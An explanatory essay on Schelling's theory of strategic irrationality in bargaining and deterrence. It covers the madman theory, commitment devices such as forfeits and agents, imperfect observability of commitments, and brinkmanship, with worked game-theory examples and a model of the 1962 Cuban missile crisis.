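# The strategic advantage of apparent irrationality in bargaining and deterrence

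## When is it a disadvantage to be seen as rational?

In bargaining and deterrence, a person appears irrational when opponents expect, rightly or wrongly, that once they refuse a demand or defy a threat, he will be unable or unwilling to do what is best for himself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that this reputation can be an asset, because others can push a visibly reasonable person around, knowing that he will take a bad deal over no deal. Schelling's cases ranged from nuclear war to house prices and the discipline of children. President Richard Nixon later supplied the best-known label for one version of the idea, the "madman theory".

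### Threats and rational choice

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's best move depends on what the others will do. Schelling took rationality to mean behaviour that follows from "a conscious calculation of advantages", based on an explicit and consistent set of values. In the mathematical version, each outcome has a payoff, a number that represents everything the player cares about in that outcome. A rational player chooses the action with the highest average payoff, given what he expects the others to do. A player may care about anything, so a miser and a martyr can both be rational.

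A threat is a declaration, in words or by conduct, that one will hurt the other side unless it complies. Carrying it out usually hurts the threatener too, as when strikers lose wages or a country at war loses soldiers. Branislav Slantchev points out in lecture notes on credible commitments that a threat burdens its maker if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds. A threat is credible when the target believes that the threatener would carry it out after a refusal, even though the threat has by then failed and carrying it out would only hurt the threatener. A threatener known to be rational will have trouble convincing the target of this.

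Deterrence uses threats to stop an action not yet taken. Compellence, Schelling's (1966) term in *The Art of Commitment*, uses threats to make someone act or give something up. He illustrated the difference with cars. A driver who parks across the road deters, because any approaching driver must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move must drive so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange. Both kinds of threat also need assurance, the target's confidence that complying will bring safety. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if standing still is safe.

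### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the simplest model in which being rational is a disadvantage. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced it in 1982, according to EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*. Two players have 100 points to divide, and they play only once. The proposer names a split. If the responder accepts it, they divide the points that way; otherwise both get nothing.

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back. The responder decides last, and one who cares only about points will accept an offer of 1 point or more because the alternative is 0. The proposer can predict this. Since the responder would accept 1 point as readily as 50, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99.

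Suppose the proposer knows that this responder refuses anything below 40. An offer of 39 or less brings the proposer nothing, an offer of 40 brings 60, and a higher offer brings less. So the proposer offers 40, and the responder is 39 points better off without having had to refuse anything.

A reputation for stubbornness can help the responder even if the proposer isn't sure the responder is stubborn. Let *q* be the proposer's estimate of the probability that the responder is stubborn rather than willing to accept any offer. An offer of 1 is then worth 99(1 − *q*) to the proposer on average, while an offer of 40 is worth 60 for certain. The larger offer is better for the proposer when *q* exceeds 39/99, or about 39 percent.

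A sensible responder can't simply announce a minimum of 40, because the threat to refuse less isn't credible. The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium, which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines as a prediction of everyone's strategy in which each player's own strategy is the best reply to the rest. "Refuse below 40" and "offer 40" meet that definition, as would the same pair at 70. Backward induction is stricter because it requires a plan to be the best one at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. If the offer were 39, the responder would lose 39 points by refusing, so a responder who cares only about points would accept. The stricter test therefore eliminates every equilibrium in which the responder gets more than one point.

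Real people do refuse low offers. *Subgame Perfect Application*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, reports an experiment with 1,000 units to divide. At the highest stakes, proposers offered 423 on average, and responders still turned down 12 of the 32 offers below 250. The slides leave open whether these refusals violate rationality or whether the experimenters had the payoffs wrong, since people may value equity or feel emotions that money does not measure. Van Damme (2014) draws the same distinction in a retrospective, separating motivation (what drives people) from rationality (how they reason). Someone who would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer may be reasoning perfectly well. Whether the refusal is rational makes no difference to the proposer, as long as it is predictable.

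### The 100-point game

In the ultimatum game, one player decides last, but many disputes have no fixed order of moves. In the 100-point game, both players choose at the same time whether to be flexible or firm, where being firm means insisting on 80 points. Two flexible players get 50 each. A firm player gets 80 against a flexible one, who gets 20. If both are firm, both get nothing. Each cell below lists A's points first.

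| | B flexible | B firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A firm** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

A does best to be flexible if it expects B to be firm, since 20 beats 0, and firm if it expects B to be flexible, since 80 beats 50. The same is true for B. The two outcomes in which one player is firm and the other is flexible are therefore stable, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. The even split, which an outsider would probably recommend, is not stable, because either player could move from 50 to 80 by turning firm.

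Nothing in the payoffs favours one stable outcome over the other. Myerson analyses a similar game, in which two people must each claim or defer over an asset that both can reach, and treats its two stable outcomes as different conventions about who owns the asset. He credits Schelling with the insight that anything in the players' surroundings or history that leads them to expect one equilibrium can lead them to play it. A shared belief about one player's character could have this effect.

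Suppose A thinks B will be firm with probability *p*. Being flexible then brings A 50 − 30*p* on average, and being firm brings 80 − 80*p*, so A does better by being flexible once *p* passes 60 percent. If B is a hothead whom A thinks 70 percent likely to hold out, B gets the 80 points. A calm player who makes the same demand without that reputation may not get them, because A knows that this player also prefers 20 points to nothing.

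Two rational players with nothing to tell them apart can also end up in a third equilibrium, in which each is firm with a probability of 60 percent. The deal then fails 36 percent of the time, and each player averages 32 points, well below the 50 they would get by splitting evenly.

### Schelling's argument

Schelling described the same difficulty in haggling. If a house is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, there is a range of prices that both prefer to no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. Each side concedes only when it thinks the other will not, so the advantage goes to whoever cannot or will not concede. Much of his second chapter is about deliberately putting oneself in that position by giving up one's own options.

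His first chapter makes the more general claim that in a conflict it is not always an advantage to be "inalienably and manifestly rational". The word "manifestly" matters here. In both games above, the sensible player loses because his opponent knows he is sensible. Being sensible would hurt him much less if he could hide it.

Schelling's most quoted illustration is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Neither he nor the householder wants a stabbing, so the householder has little reason to believe the threat if the man seems composed. Schelling observed that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then looks as if he might carry out the threat.

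Being unreasonable can make a person's threats more credible, and it can also protect that person from threats. Schelling had heard, at second hand, that inmates of mental hospitals seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury ("I'll cut a vein in my arm if you don't let me…"), which lends force to their demands. They also cultivate an inability to hear or understand, or a reputation for losing control, so the staff have little to gain by threatening them with punishment. Small children have this second advantage without trying. Schelling compared an adult's failed attempts to stop a small child from hurting a dog with Western attempts to threaten Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, who was in dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. In a 1966 chapter, he described how Mossadegh wept and wore pajamas while diplomats wondered whether he understood their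 warnings. He added that when a threat cannot get through, "you very likely will not even make it."

These are anecdotes, and Schelling himself presents the hospital story as hearsay. Later events also count against the Iranian example. In 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup that removed Mossadegh, which suggests that an opponent who gives up on threats may turn to force.

The examples all rest on Schelling's view that rationality is "a collection of attributes", which can fail one at a time. A person may have inconsistent values, calculate badly or be unable to receive messages. Chance may affect the decision or its transmission. A government may consist of people who want different things and do not act as one. Schelling wrote that Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor may all have been irrational in some way, but by no means in the same way.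 He also included attributes outside the mind, such as one's hearing aid, the reliability of the mails and the legal system. People can therefore disable one attribute and keep the rest. Schelling's examples of useful disabilities include the secret ballot, which leaves voters unable to prove how they voted and so hardly worth intimidating, and a law in England long ago that severely punished people for buying off pirates who raided the coast.

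The claim has limits, most of which Schelling stated himself. It applies where the parties have both conflicting and common interests. If they want the same thing, each gains by being predictable, and if they have nothing in common, not even a wish to avoid mutual disaster, there is nothing to bargain over. The opponent must also notice the unreasonableness and be reasonable enough to respond to it, because two stubborn players in the 100-point game get nothing. By 1966 Schelling doubted that the US government could use the method. He thought Americans lacked the character of fanatics and would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity."

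### Where the idea came from

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, Schelling traced the central idea to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing his ideas in practice, before writing them up in the essay that became chapter 2.

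In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, a young strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave six public lectures in Boston on "The Art of Coercion". One survives as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). It starts from the problem that threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would harm the person making them, and offers four remedies: bind oneself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or, as with Hitler, be irrational). Another lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", covered the fourth remedy. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019), a study of how different kinds of perceived madness affect bargaining under threat of force, calls that lecture the first and most complete statement of the madman theory.

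Neither man recommended the tactic. Ellsberg described all six lectures as "an abstract analysis of the role of threats in bargaining" in a letter to the Harvard *Crimson*, and he later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. The historian Jeffrey Kimball agrees in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* that the strategists of the late 1950s analysed the idea without advocating it, and adds that rulers had practised it for millennia. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes wise to simulate madness.

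### Five things that pass for irrationality

Ellsberg's lecture on madness distinguished blackmailers who seem mad because they are unpredictable from those who are "perfectly predictable, consistent, rational" but have payoffs that nobody expected. McManus builds on that distinction. Schelling's examples require a finer one, because at least five conditions can make a person look impossible to reason with, and only some of them are irrational in the game theorist's sense.

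Negotiators are inflexible when they have no power to concede or would face a heavy penalty for conceding. Schelling describes union negotiators who work their members up to expect $2 an hour, so that the negotiators would lose their positions if they settled for the $1.60 on offer. Letting a strike go ahead is then rational because it is the best choice they have left, even though it looks pig-headed to the employer.

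Unavailability and ignorance work differently, because the bargainer could give in but does not know about the demand. In game theory, a choice's rationality depends on the information the chooser has, so a person who never received a threat is not irrational to ignore it. Schelling used "irrationality" more loosely, to include trouble receiving messages. A child who hears the threat but cannot work out what follows from it is better classed under error.

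Ordinary speech and game theory differ most sharply over whether extreme preferences are irrational. McManus lists an unusually low cost of war, an unusually high value placed on the disputed issue, and an unusual appetite for risk. People call a leader mad for thinking a minor issue worth any number of dead, but she notes that the usual definition in game theory does not make such a leader irrational. A player in the 100-point game who would rather both sides get nothing than accept 20 does best by standing firm, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can count on that firmness, so being seen as rational does the player no harm.

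An unpredictable actor may be irrational or rational, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Ellsberg's blackmailer, whom he calls "at least 1% likely to do anything" (quoted in McManus), may really be driven by his moods, and a leader who orders an attack in a fit of anger without weighing the result is irrational in the strict sense. But in the third equilibrium of the 100-point game, two fully rational players are also unpredictable, because each stands firm 60 percent of the time. People with steady aims are unpredictable too when outsiders have not worked out what those aims are.

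Real errors, such as contradictory values, a botched calculation or an act that defeats the person's own purpose, are irrational by any definition. They can still help the person who makes them, but only if the opponent expects them. Suppose a responder would reject any offer below 40 points because of an arithmetic mistake. A proposer who knows this will offer 40, but one who assumes the responder is competent and offers 1 will be rejected, and the responder will get nothing.

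## How does giving up options win concessions?

A commitment is a visible, hard-to-reverse step that removes some of a person's own options or makes them less attractive to him. Such a step is pointless at best for someone acting alone, since nobody has to use an option he dislikes. It can help in bargaining because the opponent's offer depends on what he expects the bargainer to refuse. Myerson quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of "an ability or inability to make firm commitments".

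### The house sale

Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. Schelling's answer was to make the claim true, because true statements are easier to prove than false ones. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. That would convince the seller, but the buyer would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. He needs a change that leaves him worse off only if he pays more than $16,000.

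So he bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The bet is on record, the courts will enforce it, and he shows it to the seller. If he paid $17,000, he would also owe the $5,000, for a total of $22,000 on a house worth $20,000 to him. He would rather walk away, as he would at any price above $16,000. A seller who prefers $16,000 to keeping the house does best to accept it, unless he is angry enough to refuse out of spite. If the seller accepts, the buyer pays $4,000 less than the house is worth to him and owes nothing on the bet.

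The forfeit has to be large enough to cancel whatever the buyer would gain by giving in, which is nearly $4,000 at a price just over $16,000. With only $2,000 at stake, the buyer would still pay up to $18,000, and a seller who worked this out would ask for that much.

### Moving first in the 100-point game

Suppose that A now chooses first in the 100-point game, and B sees A's choice before choosing. B will give way if A is firm and hold out if A is flexible, so A chooses to be firm and gets 80.

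B loses because it has the final say over whether there is a deal. A has left B with what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to prevent a crash.

A can also win without moving first, by making a bet like the house buyer's. Suppose A arranges, in B's sight, to forfeit 25 points if it is flexible:

| | B flexible | B firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible** | 25, 50 | −5, 80 |
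| **A firm** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Both of A's payoffs in the top row have fallen by 25, and nothing else has changed. Yet the loss helps A bargain, because A now does better by being firm whatever B does, since 80 beats 25 and 0 beats −5. B can see this, so it settles for 20. Any forfeit above 20 points would have worked, because A would otherwise get 20 by giving in to a firm opponent and 0 by being firm.

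A threat requires a more complicated commitment, because the threatener has to commit himself to a response and not just to an action. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game wants to be offered 40 points. He has to bind himself to refuse anything less while staying free to accept 40, because if he bound himself to refuse every offer, the proposer would have no reason to offer him anything.

### Agents, reputations and voters

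Schelling admitted that the house buyer's bet was artificial, and he thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They have to use whatever their institutions provide.

A bargainer can also give up options by using an agent with fixed instructions. The buyer may be acting for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Arguing with him won't raise the price, because nobody in the room has the power to pay more. Government negotiators are in a similar position when a statute limits what they can concede and the legislature will not reconvene in time to change it. An agent may also have incentives that his employer lacks. A motorist who threatens to sue over a small accident may not mean it, but his insurance company has more reason to follow through because it has a reputation to maintain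 for future accidents.

A bargainer can also commit to a demand without an agent, by staking its reputation on it. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would badly weaken its position with all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union has no comparable reputation to stake, so the union has the advantage. This commitment works only if outsiders learn both what the union demanded and what it accepted. The employer may therefore try to keep the talks secret, or to replace part of the wage claim with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate. The union's original demand is less convincing once it can back down without appearing to.

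Governments going into international talks often make public statements that stir up opinion at home, so that even small concessions will bring charges of appeasement. Schelling noted that this tactic may not be equally available to democratic and totalitarian governments. Presumably it works best for leaders whom an angry public can remove.

The demand also has to be one that a person might plausibly refuse to abandon. It is hard to believe that a union will never go below $2.0714 an hour, since $2.0244 would be nearly as good. It is easier to believe that the union won't abandon the principle of cost-of-living increases, even if the formula happens to yield $2.0714.

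### Making it stick

Each of these devices works only if the step is irreversible, the opponent sees and understands it, and it comes before he has committed himself.

The seller may be able to undo the house buyer's bet. If the house sells for $16,000, the third party collects nothing, so the seller can offer him, say, $200 to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party is better off taking the $200, which frees the buyer to pay $19,000 again. Schelling explained that the forfeit only moves money from one person to another, so if all three can negotiate together, the range of possible prices is the same as before the bet. The buyer can protect himself by betting with so many people that bringing them all together would cost too much. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and could stay in business only by never renegotiating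 one.

Opponents can also undo a commitment by arguing about what it means. If a union has vowed to win a raise in line with "productivity", which has several meanings, the employer can offer a smaller raise and help the union explain how it keeps the promise. Schelling therefore advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement about when they must carry it out.

To show why understanding and timing matter, Schelling described a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first says "$16,000, cross my heart" or "$19,000, cross my heart" gets that price. But if the buyer or seller knows that the other doesn't recognise the vow, swearing is dangerous, because the other may commit himself in some other way and leave them with no deal. They can also end up with no deal if they bargain by letter, since each may have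 sworn before the other's letter arrives.

Someone who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because no message can stop him from committing himself. But he must be out of reach before the other side makes an irreversible threat. After that, Schelling wrote, it does no good to be "out of town" when the messenger arrives.

### What if the opponent can't quite see?

*The Paradox of Commitment* (2014), a post on a game theory course blog, retells the standard example of a hidden commitment, the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will go off automatically after a nuclear attack. The machine ought to deter everyone, but the Americans learn about it only when their bombers can no longer be recalled.

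Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that models of commitment assume the second player observes the first player's move perfectly. He found that even a slight error in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game whose payoffs resemble those of two firms deciding how much to produce. The labels below are simplified, and the payoff to the leader (the first player) is listed first.

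| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader mild** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who sees the leader's move will yield to a tough leader and resist a mild one, so the leader chooses to be tough and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain the leader was tough, she will dismiss a report of "mild" as an error and yield anyway. But if she will yield regardless of the report, the leader would rather be mild and get 6.40. She can work this out, so she cannot be certain he was tough. The only stable pair of definite choices is the one they would have made if they had moved simultaneously, in which the leader is mild, the follower resists, and the leader gets 3.20.

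The 100-point game is less vulnerable because A has no wish to switch once B has given way, so the outcome in which A is firm and B is flexible remains stable despite the noise. But A is no longer guaranteed that outcome, because the opposite one is stable again too. If B is sure that A has been flexible, B will dismiss any report of firmness as a mistake. Bagwell's result is most damaging to commitments that the leader would want to reverse as soon as they have worked.

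Several later papers defended the first mover's advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. With a one percent error rate, the game above has an equilibrium in which the leader is tough 99 percent of the time. The follower always yields to a report of "tough" and yields to a report of "mild" about half the time. By Huck and Müller's formulas, the leader averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), extended the result to games with more players. Outside special cases, when the noise is small, rational players can still come close to at least one outcome they could reach with perfect observation.

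People may not find such an equilibrium even though it exists. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler compared various ways players might learn or adapt over time. Only one led uniquely to the outcome that favours the leader, and in typical cases the players ended up where Bagwell predicted.

Students in Berlin did not. Huck and Müller had 20 pairs play at each of three error rates, for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions the leaders hid their choices in envelopes and drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the report on the outside would be accurate. With one percent error, 13 of the 20 leaders were tough in the first round and 19 in the last. With ten percent, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise clearly made leaders hesitate at first, but with experience they became more willing to commit themselves, and most followers gave way.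 (With no noise at all the number slipped from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom.)

A related difficulty arises when observing the leader's move has a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the move were hidden. The course blog explains that a follower who is confident the leader has committed has no reason to pay to check, and a leader who knows that nobody will check has no reason to commit. This is true even when both would gain from a commitment.

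The blog called it "quite silly" to conclude that commitment is impossible, since people plainly do commit themselves and others notice. Commitments may come in so many versions that the follower has reason to learn the details. The follower may also suspect that this particular leader is an opportunist, or may be unable to avoid looking. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the advantage returns once the model allows for players who are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that if the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, a mixed equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment. The negative results seem to depend on a degree of mutual certainty that real opponents rarely have.

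### Secret instructions

Visibility matters just as much when the commitment consists of an agent's instructions. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, describe an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer the responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. A responder who plays for himself will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose the responder instead hires an agent who earns a fee only by rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one. A proposer who has read the contract will offer $5, and the responder gains as long as the agent's fee and the cost of hiring total less than $4.

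*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies the idea to companies. When firms compete by choosing quantities, each owner does best to pay the manager more for extra output than that output adds to profit. The manager then produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and a rival who knows this has reason to cut back. When firms compete on the prices of differentiated goods, the result reverses, and owners pay managers less for extra output than it adds to profit. An owner can therefore gain by committing to a manager who competes less aggressively than the owner would, as well as to one who competes more aggressively.

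But rivals seldom get to read a manager's contract, and Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that secret contracts mostly can't commit anyone. An opponent can't react to terms he can't see, so the employer is free to give the agent whatever instructions best answer the opponent's expected behaviour. An owner might show a rival an aggressive contract and later secretly sign a milder one. Knowing this, the rival ignores the aggressive contract, and the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the owners had played the game themselves.

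The result holds only if everyone knows that some contract would make the agent act just as the employer wishes, and if the employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that an employer adopts for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may commit the agent as a side effect.

Koçkesen and Ok found another solution, for cases where the proposer cannot read the contract but can see that he is facing an agent. A responder who hired someone merely to accept $1 would have paid for something he could have done himself for free. The proposer can therefore infer that the agent has tougher instructions, and he offers $5. This assumes that the responder cannot secretly renegotiate the contract and that the proposer takes the hiring to be deliberate. Real companies may not behave this way,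 however. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) compared a model of this kind with estimates of what managers earned for sales and profits, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions.

### Inflexible but predictable

To someone who doesn't know about the bet, the house buyer looks absurdly stubborn, because he would rather lose a house worth $20,000 to him than pay $16,001. But the bet makes refusing his best choice, and the seller can predict how he will respond to any price.

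Being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage in a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In bargaining, however, it is an advantage to adopt "a mode of behavior that the other party will take for granted," and Schelling thought this was the sharpest difference between the two.

B does not have to be certain that A will stand firm. In the 100-point game, B gives way once B's estimate of that probability passes 60 percent. But A gains nothing by leaving B unsure. If the estimate falls below 60 percent, B will stand firm too, and A will get nothing if it really has committed itself.

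## When does unpredictability help a threat, and when does it weaken it?

A player who commits to standing firm in the 100-point game loses 20 points if the opponent is firm too. Carrying out other threats would do the threatener far more harm. If a government claimed to have bound itself to start a nuclear war over a minor border dispute, an opponent would doubt it, because the war would destroy that government too. In chapters 7 and 8 of his 1960 book, Schelling proposed that the government could instead threaten a risk of war, letting a process it does not fully control determine whether war happens.

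### Rocking the boat

Suppose one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other won't believe it. But if the speaker starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has good reason to row. The speaker only has to be willing to run a small chance of drowning for a short time, and rocking the boat proves that he is.

In brinkmanship, one side creates a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, so that the other gives way first. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where someone may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the opponent roped to him. He rejected the usual picture of a cliff edge, where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

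The ideal instrument for forcing an opponent to act would be a box containing a roulette wheel. Once its owner switches it on, he cannot switch it off until the opponent meets his demand. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war. At 1 percent a day, the chance of war within a month is about 26 percent. The daily odds must be low because, when a threat is meant to make someone act, the punishment often has to begin before he complies. A person might start a process that carries a small daily risk of disaster, but nobody would start one certain to end in disaster in the hope of stopping it in time.

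A threat that creates only a risk of war also survives defiance better than a firm one. If a government vows to retaliate and then doesn't, its next vow is less credible. If it creates a one-in-twenty risk of war and no war comes, the other side has learned very little, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game safe. And if the opponent could not have backed down, making the threat was a mistake, but the government still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war.

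Schelling thought that much of Western strategy already worked this way, whether or not governments realised it. He saw the American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, whereas people usually described them as a single trip wire that would either set off a general war or fail to. On this view, a small force can deter an attack even if it would lose the local battle, because any fighting might escalate. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

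### How much risk is enough?

In Ellsberg's 1959 lecture on blackmail, the victim can comply or refuse, and if it refuses, the threatener can accept the refusal or punish it. Suppose the victim loses *C* by complying and *D* if punished. If the threatener punishes a refusal with probability *p*, the victim loses *pD* on average by refusing. It does better to comply when *pD* is greater than *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. That fraction is the victim's critical risk, the largest chance of punishment it would run rather than comply.

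If conceding would mean a loss of 10 and disaster a loss of 50, the critical risk is 20 percent. Raising the loss from disaster to 1,000 lowers the critical risk to 1 percent, so a slight chance of nuclear war might persuade a government to concede when a much larger chance of a trade dispute would not. Both losses and the risk are the victim's own estimates, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art, beyond the scope of logic.

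A threat that works never has to be carried out, but Schelling argued that a threatener still has reason to limit its size, because threats sometimes fail for reasons he can't foresee. He may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may go astray, or the target may already have committed itself. In an invented example that follows Schelling's reasoning, the threatener gains 10 if the target complies and loses 100 in a disaster, and one target in five will refuse no matter what. If he threatens certain disaster, he can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, and would do better to make no threat. If he threatens a 25 percent chance of disaster, the other four targets still comply, because 25 percent is above their critical risk. His average is now 8 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 100, or 3. Above 40 percent, the threat is no longer worth making. Chance helps here only by reducing an oversized threat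 to a size the threatener can bear.

### Is the target safe if it complies?

A watchdog meant to deter trespassers may also bite some people who keep out. In Schelling's formula for this case, these accidental bites make the threat less valuable to the dog's owner but don't change the target's threshold. The formula fits accidents that happen before the target can choose whether to obey. But if the dog may bite people even after they obey, they have less reason to obey, and the critical-risk rule must also include the probability of being bitten despite obeying.

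Let *r* be the chance of disaster after compliance. Refusing still costs *pD* on average, while complying now costs *C* + *rD*. The target therefore complies only if (*p* − *r*) × *D* is greater than *C*. This is an illustration and not a formula from Ellsberg or Schelling, and it assumes that the disaster is equally bad either way. Take *C* = 10 and *D* = 50 again, with three threateners:

| Threatener | *p* | *r* | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | (*p* − *r*) × *D* | Target complies? |
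|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Wild only when refused | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25 | 12.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Wild regardless | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 5 | No |

The man who is wild whatever the target does is the most dangerous of the three, but he gets no more than the calm one. The target expects to suffer either way, so it may as well keep the 10 points. In this example, it gives in only if refusing raises its chance of being harmed by more than 20 percentage points.

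Making a threatener fiercer can help even if it also makes him more dangerous to people who obey, as long as disobeying remains sufficiently riskier than obeying. For example, suppose a dog that bites only trespassers has to bite more than 20 percent of them to deter anyone. If it is also half as likely to bite people who keep out as those who trespass, it has to bite more than 40 percent of trespassers. If it is four-fifths as likely to bite people who keep out, even biting every trespasser is not enough.

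The table leaves out a third option, attacking the threatener. Schelling warned that a country with too great a capacity for surprise attack might lead its enemy to strike first, because the enemy would fear losing its own weapons. A target in the bottom row has an obvious reason to consider attacking, since it faces at least an even chance of disaster however it answers the threat.

### Thirteen days in 1962

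In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded the missiles' removal and announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would remove them. Kennedy had offered not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey later.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, analyse the blockade of Cuba as brinkmanship. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but Kennedy did not fully control it once it began. The US Navy mostly followed its standard procedures, although the defense secretary had told it to go more gently. A Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American plane because he read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. A Soviet submarine captain mistook flares from American aircraft for an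 attack and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's account, which Dixit and colleagues retell, a signalman got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, so the officer behind him, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside when an American destroyer signalled an apology. The captain then cancelled the order.

The torpedo put no pressure on Kennedy, since the Americans didn't know it was there. Brinkmanship works only through risks that the other side recognises, though both sides are also exposed to risks it doesn't recognise. Estimates of the chance of war varied widely at the time. Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1 and 1 percent, because they thought any rational Khrushchev would have to back down. Kennedy put it at 20 percent on the day the blockade took effect.

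Dixit and colleagues built a model of the crisis with thirteen steps, one for each day. At each step either side can concede. If neither does, disaster may strike, and the probability rises each day. A side gains 1 point by winning and loses 1 by conceding to a firm opponent. In a disaster, each side loses between 0 and 10 points, and only that side knows how many.

The last day is the easiest to solve, because disaster is then certain unless somebody gives way. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent gives way. A player who concedes loses 1 − *q* on average. A player who stands firm gets *q*, minus (1 − *q*) times the loss from disaster. Conceding is therefore better if the loss from disaster is more than 1 + *q*/(1 − *q*). That threshold is 2 if the opponent is as likely as not to yield. If the chance is only 20 percent, it falls to 1.25, and players whose loss would be between 1.25 and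 2 concede instead of holding out. A player therefore benefits from appearing not to mind disaster very much, because the opponent is then more likely to concede.

The model is solved backward from the last day. The players who most fear disaster concede early, so each day leaves a tougher group. One player in ten would never concede. In the last two days, the chance of a concession falls sharply while the risk climbs fastest. With these inputs, the chance of disaster on Saturday 27 October is near 50 percent, and the cumulative chance over the whole crisis is near 60 percent.

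Those figures depend on daily risks that Dixit and colleagues call guesses, starting at 1 percent and rising steeply in the last two days. The order in which players give way is a more reliable result, and it also fits one episode in the crisis. By 25 October the Soviet leadership was willing to withdraw in return for a promise not to invade, but had agreed to "look around" for something better. Khrushchev sent a conciliatory letter on the 26th and then demanded more, apparently because the US Navy had been lenient with ships and American newspapers had printed some dovish articles. Restraint probably reduced the danger in any given hour, but it may also have prolonged the crisis.

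In this model neither side can choose how much risk to create. The political scientist Powell gave the challenger more of a choice in a different model, where using more military power also means running more risk. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The military balance has almost no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely because of their assumptions.

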